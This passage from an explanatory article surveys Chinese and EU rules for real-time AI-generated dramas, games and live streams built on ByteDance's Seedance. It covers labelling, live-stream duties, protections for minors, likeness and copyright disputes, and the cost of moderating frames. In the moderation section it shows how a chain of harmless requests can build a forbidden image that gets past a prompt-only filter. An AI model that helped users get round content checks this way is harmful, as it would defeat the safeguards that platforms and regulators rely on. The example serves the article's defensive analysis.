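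The rules may leave an opening for scenes generated as they are watched. Platforms must monitor very short, non-professional videos that resemble dramas and respond to problems, but the rules don't explicitly require review beforehand. A one-minute scene that a viewer generates alone with a villain might count as one of these videos. ByteDance could also argue that a scene with a single viewer is not a broadcast to the public. Either argument would be awkward for the company to make if it offered the same scene to hundreds of millions of people.

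### Duties during a live stream

Since 2016, China's internet regulator has required live-streaming platforms to be able to cut off a stream immediately and to manage viewers' comments in real time. If an audience votes for a flood and the model fills the water with realistic bodies, the platform must intervene, but nobody has to approve the flood beforehand.

Hosts also have duties under a code of conduct from June 2022, which lists 31 kinds of forbidden behaviour and extends to virtual hosts made with AI. For shopping, the *直播电商监督管理办法* (2025), in force since 1 February 2026, distinguishes the platform, the operator of the live room and the person who promotes the goods. The promoter is by definition a human being, so an AI host can't hold that legal position. If an AI host gives a false price, responsibility most likely falls on the operator.

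Separate rules for digital humans are not yet final. Tang (2026), in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*, describes an April draft that covers virtual figures that simulate human appearance. The lawyer 黄春林, writing for retailers in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, notes that the draft includes figures driven by a real person. A singer whose face and body a model redraws during a live performance could therefore count as a digital human. The draft would require security assessments and algorithm filings, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*. Consultation closed on 6 May, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* lists the comments as still under consideration.

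The way viewers pay may cause more immediate trouble. On 4 April the internet regulator issued a notice on tightening the management of live-stream gifts, effective the same day, according to Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026). Selling control of a generated world to the highest bidder would attract the attention of a regulator already concerned about viewers' spending.

### Labels on generated pictures

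China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require a visible notice and a hidden mark. For a virtual scene, the visible notice must appear at the start, and the provider may repeat it during use. Many live-stream viewers join after the start, so a permanent notice in the corner would be safer. Short dramas need a notice in every episode.

The hidden mark goes into a file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it, but a game streamed to a headset may never be saved as a file. If a player records the screen, the recording won't contain the original metadata. A provider that wanted the mark to carry over to recordings would have to put it into the picture itself, as a watermark. The measures encourage this but don't require it.

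The European Union has similar rules in Article 50 of its AI Act, which would matter if ByteDance offered the model through its apps there. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Providers must mark generated sound and video so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though in an evidently fictional or artistic work the notice may be discreet so that it doesn't spoil the work.

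These duties began on 2 August 2026. EU negotiators agreed in May to give generators already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. Both dates have passed, so ByteDance would have to comply from the first day of a European launch. The duties do not require anyone to approve a world before a user enters it.

### Talking characters and children

Separate Chinese rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction (City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the measures, 2026). Providers must carry out safety assessments, take steps against addiction and give minors and elderly users extra protection (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

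The word "continuing" matters most for a drama. These rules probably don't cover a viewer questioning the villain once about the forged will. But if the heroine remembers the viewer's bad day at work and asks about it after every episode, she is close to being an AI companion, and ByteDance would have to treat her as one. The second version also has the better business case, because it is more likely to bring viewers back each evening.

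Children face tighter limits. Since September 2021, people under 18 have been allowed to play online games only between 8 and 9 pm on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Platforms may not open live-streaming accounts for children under 16, and under government guidance from 2022, they should stop minors from sending gifts. These limits apply whether or not AI made the picture, and a service can enforce them by checking users' identities at login. They are harder to enforce on a shared family headset, because a child can put it on after a parent has logged in.

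### Real people's faces and voices

On 7 September, the day of Bloomberg's report, China's Supreme People's Court issued its first guidance on AI disputes. Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* reports that making a recognisable avatar from someone's name or likeness without consent infringes that person's rights, as does training a model to produce a recognisable imitation of someone's voice. A viewer could therefore cause an infringement just by asking for a famous actor to walk into a drama.

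The guidance divides responsibility between users and companies. According to CADE's *China’s Supreme People’s Court issues AI-generated content guidelines*, a provider may be liable if it learns that its system has generated infringing content and fails to act in time. A user who deliberately prompts for harmful infringing content may also be liable. Courts can grant injunctions to prevent serious harm that would be hard to undo.

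Making a platform liable once it receives a complaint works reasonably well for a video that stays online, because the platform can take it down. But a private scene may end within a minute, before the actor whose face it shows knows it existed. Removing the scene would then achieve nothing, so the useful response would be to stop the model from drawing that face again. ByteDance would also need to log requests and images, or neither the company nor the actor could prove what had appeared.

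### Checking 20 frames a second

The check that takes the least computation is to have a language model read each typed or transcribed request before generation and refuse the forbidden ones. But this misses walking and turning, which involve no words, and harmless requests can add up to a forbidden picture. A user could get a picture of the national flag burning without mentioning it, by asking for a red cloth on a pole, then gold stars on the cloth, and finally a candle falling over beside it. A world model can also add things that nobody requested, as Genie 4 did with a motorcyclist's helmet.

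The platform therefore has to check the pictures too. At 20 frames a second, an hour of play contains

20 × 3,600 = 72,000 frames

If the checking software wrongly flagged one acceptable frame in 100,000, a player would get a false alarm about every 83 minutes on average, and a million people playing for an hour each would get 720,000 in total. Checking only two frames a second would reduce this to one false alarm per player about every 14 hours. But a forbidden image could then stay on the screen for half a second before the next check, plus the time the check takes. Other violations, such as an obscene gesture or a sexual remark, become clear only over several seconds.

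Broadcasters have long handled this problem by delaying live programmes for a few seconds. The same method suits a generated live stream, because the host can see the picture immediately while the viewers' version waits. Suppose the platform holds the picture for five seconds. Using the earlier estimates for a vote by the audience and for a player whose world comes from the cloud:

| Person waiting | Without a hold | With a five-second hold |
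|---|---|---|
| Viewer on a direct connection | 6.9 s | 11.9 s |
| Viewer on ordinary HLS delivery | 23.5 s | 28.5 s |
| Player | About 0.45 s | About 5.45 s |

Viewers could tolerate this delay. ByteDance might even avoid adding any delay to the ordinary stream by checking the video while it waits in the app's buffer. If the checker found a problem, the company could have the app skip that segment.

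The hold makes it impossible for a player to control the game. A paper plane flying at two metres a second would travel more than ten metres before the player saw the result of a turn. A game would have to show each frame almost immediately and stop the session if the checker then found something wrong. Showing an unlicensed superhero costume for half a second may be tolerable, but sexual imagery involving a child is not, even for that long. For the worst categories, a developer would need to make the model unable, or at least very unlikely, to produce the image at all.

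Human moderators can help with shared streams, where one moderator protects thousands of viewers, but they can't supervise a separate world for each viewer at scale. Hongguo has 19 million people on it at an average moment. If each had their own world, the app would need 950,000 moderators on duty, even if each moderator could watch 20 screens at once.

### The studios' complaints about Seedance

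Seedance 2.0 came out in China in February 2026, and users quickly made clips of film stars and famous characters. Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of supplying the model with a pirated library of Disney characters, including Spider-Man and Darth Vader. Other studios complained too, and their trade group, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), sent its own letter the same month. ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards.

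ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association (MPA) signed a memorandum of understanding in August, according to Chen's *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* (2026). It covers Seedance and ByteDance's image generator Seedream, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). Begeek's *ByteDance apaise Hollywood dans la bataille autour de l’IA générative* (2026) adds that it also covers AI tools in TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina, the international version of Jimeng. ByteDance has added safeguards to Seedance since the dispute, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026).

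The agreement eased the conflict over what users can generate, but Begeek notes that court battles over copyright continue. In October, MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reported that ByteDance must face a separate American lawsuit alleging that it wrongly copied YouTube videos to train generators such as MagicVideo. A real-time model based on Seedance would be subject to any dispute over Seedance's training data. It would also need new safeguards, because a filter designed for finished clips can examine the whole clip before the user sees it, which isn't possible when video is watched as it is made.

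### When a player asks for a protected character

A studio that wants Spider-Man in a game negotiates a licence, and its lawyers can check every scene before release. In a generated world, a player can ask for him halfway through a session, and "a man in a red and blue suit who swings from webs" would probably be enough without his name. Someone could also hold a toy up to the camera and ask the model to make it walk. A filter that looks for names would miss both requests, so it has to recognise the character in the picture.

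The legal question is whether the player or the company made the copy, since the player chose the character but the company trained the model and generated the picture. Chinese courts have approached this in different ways. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI image service liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and required it to block prompts that produced them. A Hangzhou court held a platform liable for helping users infringe after they uploaded small add-on models trained on Ultraman pictures. Zhao writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Supreme People's Court's guidance leaves questions about copyright and model training open.

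In the United States, Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing the image generator Midjourney, which has asked the court to narrow the case. In March, the Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The studios argue that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. If that argument succeeds, promoting a model with a demonstration of an original paper plane would be much safer than with one in which the presenter asks for a lightsaber.

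The harm to a copyright owner also depends on the size of the audience. Disney loses little business when one player generates Spider-Man for a minute, and it would have trouble finding out. A host who generates him in front of a million viewers is much closer to putting on an unlicensed show, and recordings of the stream can serve as evidence. Live streams therefore carry the greater copyright risk, even though they have the easiest position under China's review rules.

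In China, altering a fictional character can cause trouble even if nobody owns the rights. MLex's *Chinese regulator plans monthlong crackdown on AI-manipulated videos* (2025) reports that the broadcasting regulator planned a month-long campaign from 1 January 2026 against AI-altered videos of classic literature and national heroes. The targets included videos that distorted the original characters or added graphic violence. ByteDance could therefore face a problem if a user turned the Monkey King of *Journey to the West* into a murderer, even though he is long out of copyright.

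### Whether anyone should approve a world in advance

Approval before release is most justified for content that software judges badly. A human reviewer can tell whether a story mocks a historical figure or merely shows one being mocked, and can reject a drama before a child sees it. *AI剧集“上星”，合规管理面临新挑战* (2026), a newspaper report on AI series reaching satellite television, cites experts who want more detailed review standards for different kinds of AI drama. Their concern is more serious when scenes are generated for individual viewers. Many people can report a harmful finished episode, but a harmful private scene may have only one viewer, who may be the person who asked for it.

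A rule that dramas must be released exactly as approved would prohibit scenes generated in response to the viewer. ByteDance could comply only by letting viewers choose among finished scenes, which doesn't require a real-time model. Live streaming is good evidence that China can accept content that hasn't been approved in advance. A host can say something forbidden at any moment, but the authorities allow live streams and require platforms to be ready to stop them.

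Regulators could instead approve the limits of a generated world. Part of this system already exists in China, where providers of generation services that can influence public opinion must file their algorithms, as 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). For a drama, a producer could submit the characters' faces, the locations, the permitted topics and a few hundred recorded test sessions. Inspectors could later compare the drama's logs with the approved submission.

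This would work well for the minute in the villain's office. The villain needs one room, one face and a short list of secrets she may reveal, and viewers would lose little if she refused to discuss politics. It would do much more harm to a game whose main attraction is that players can ask for anything. The reviewers would have to decide in advance which requests to allow, and players would soon find many that the reviewers had left out.
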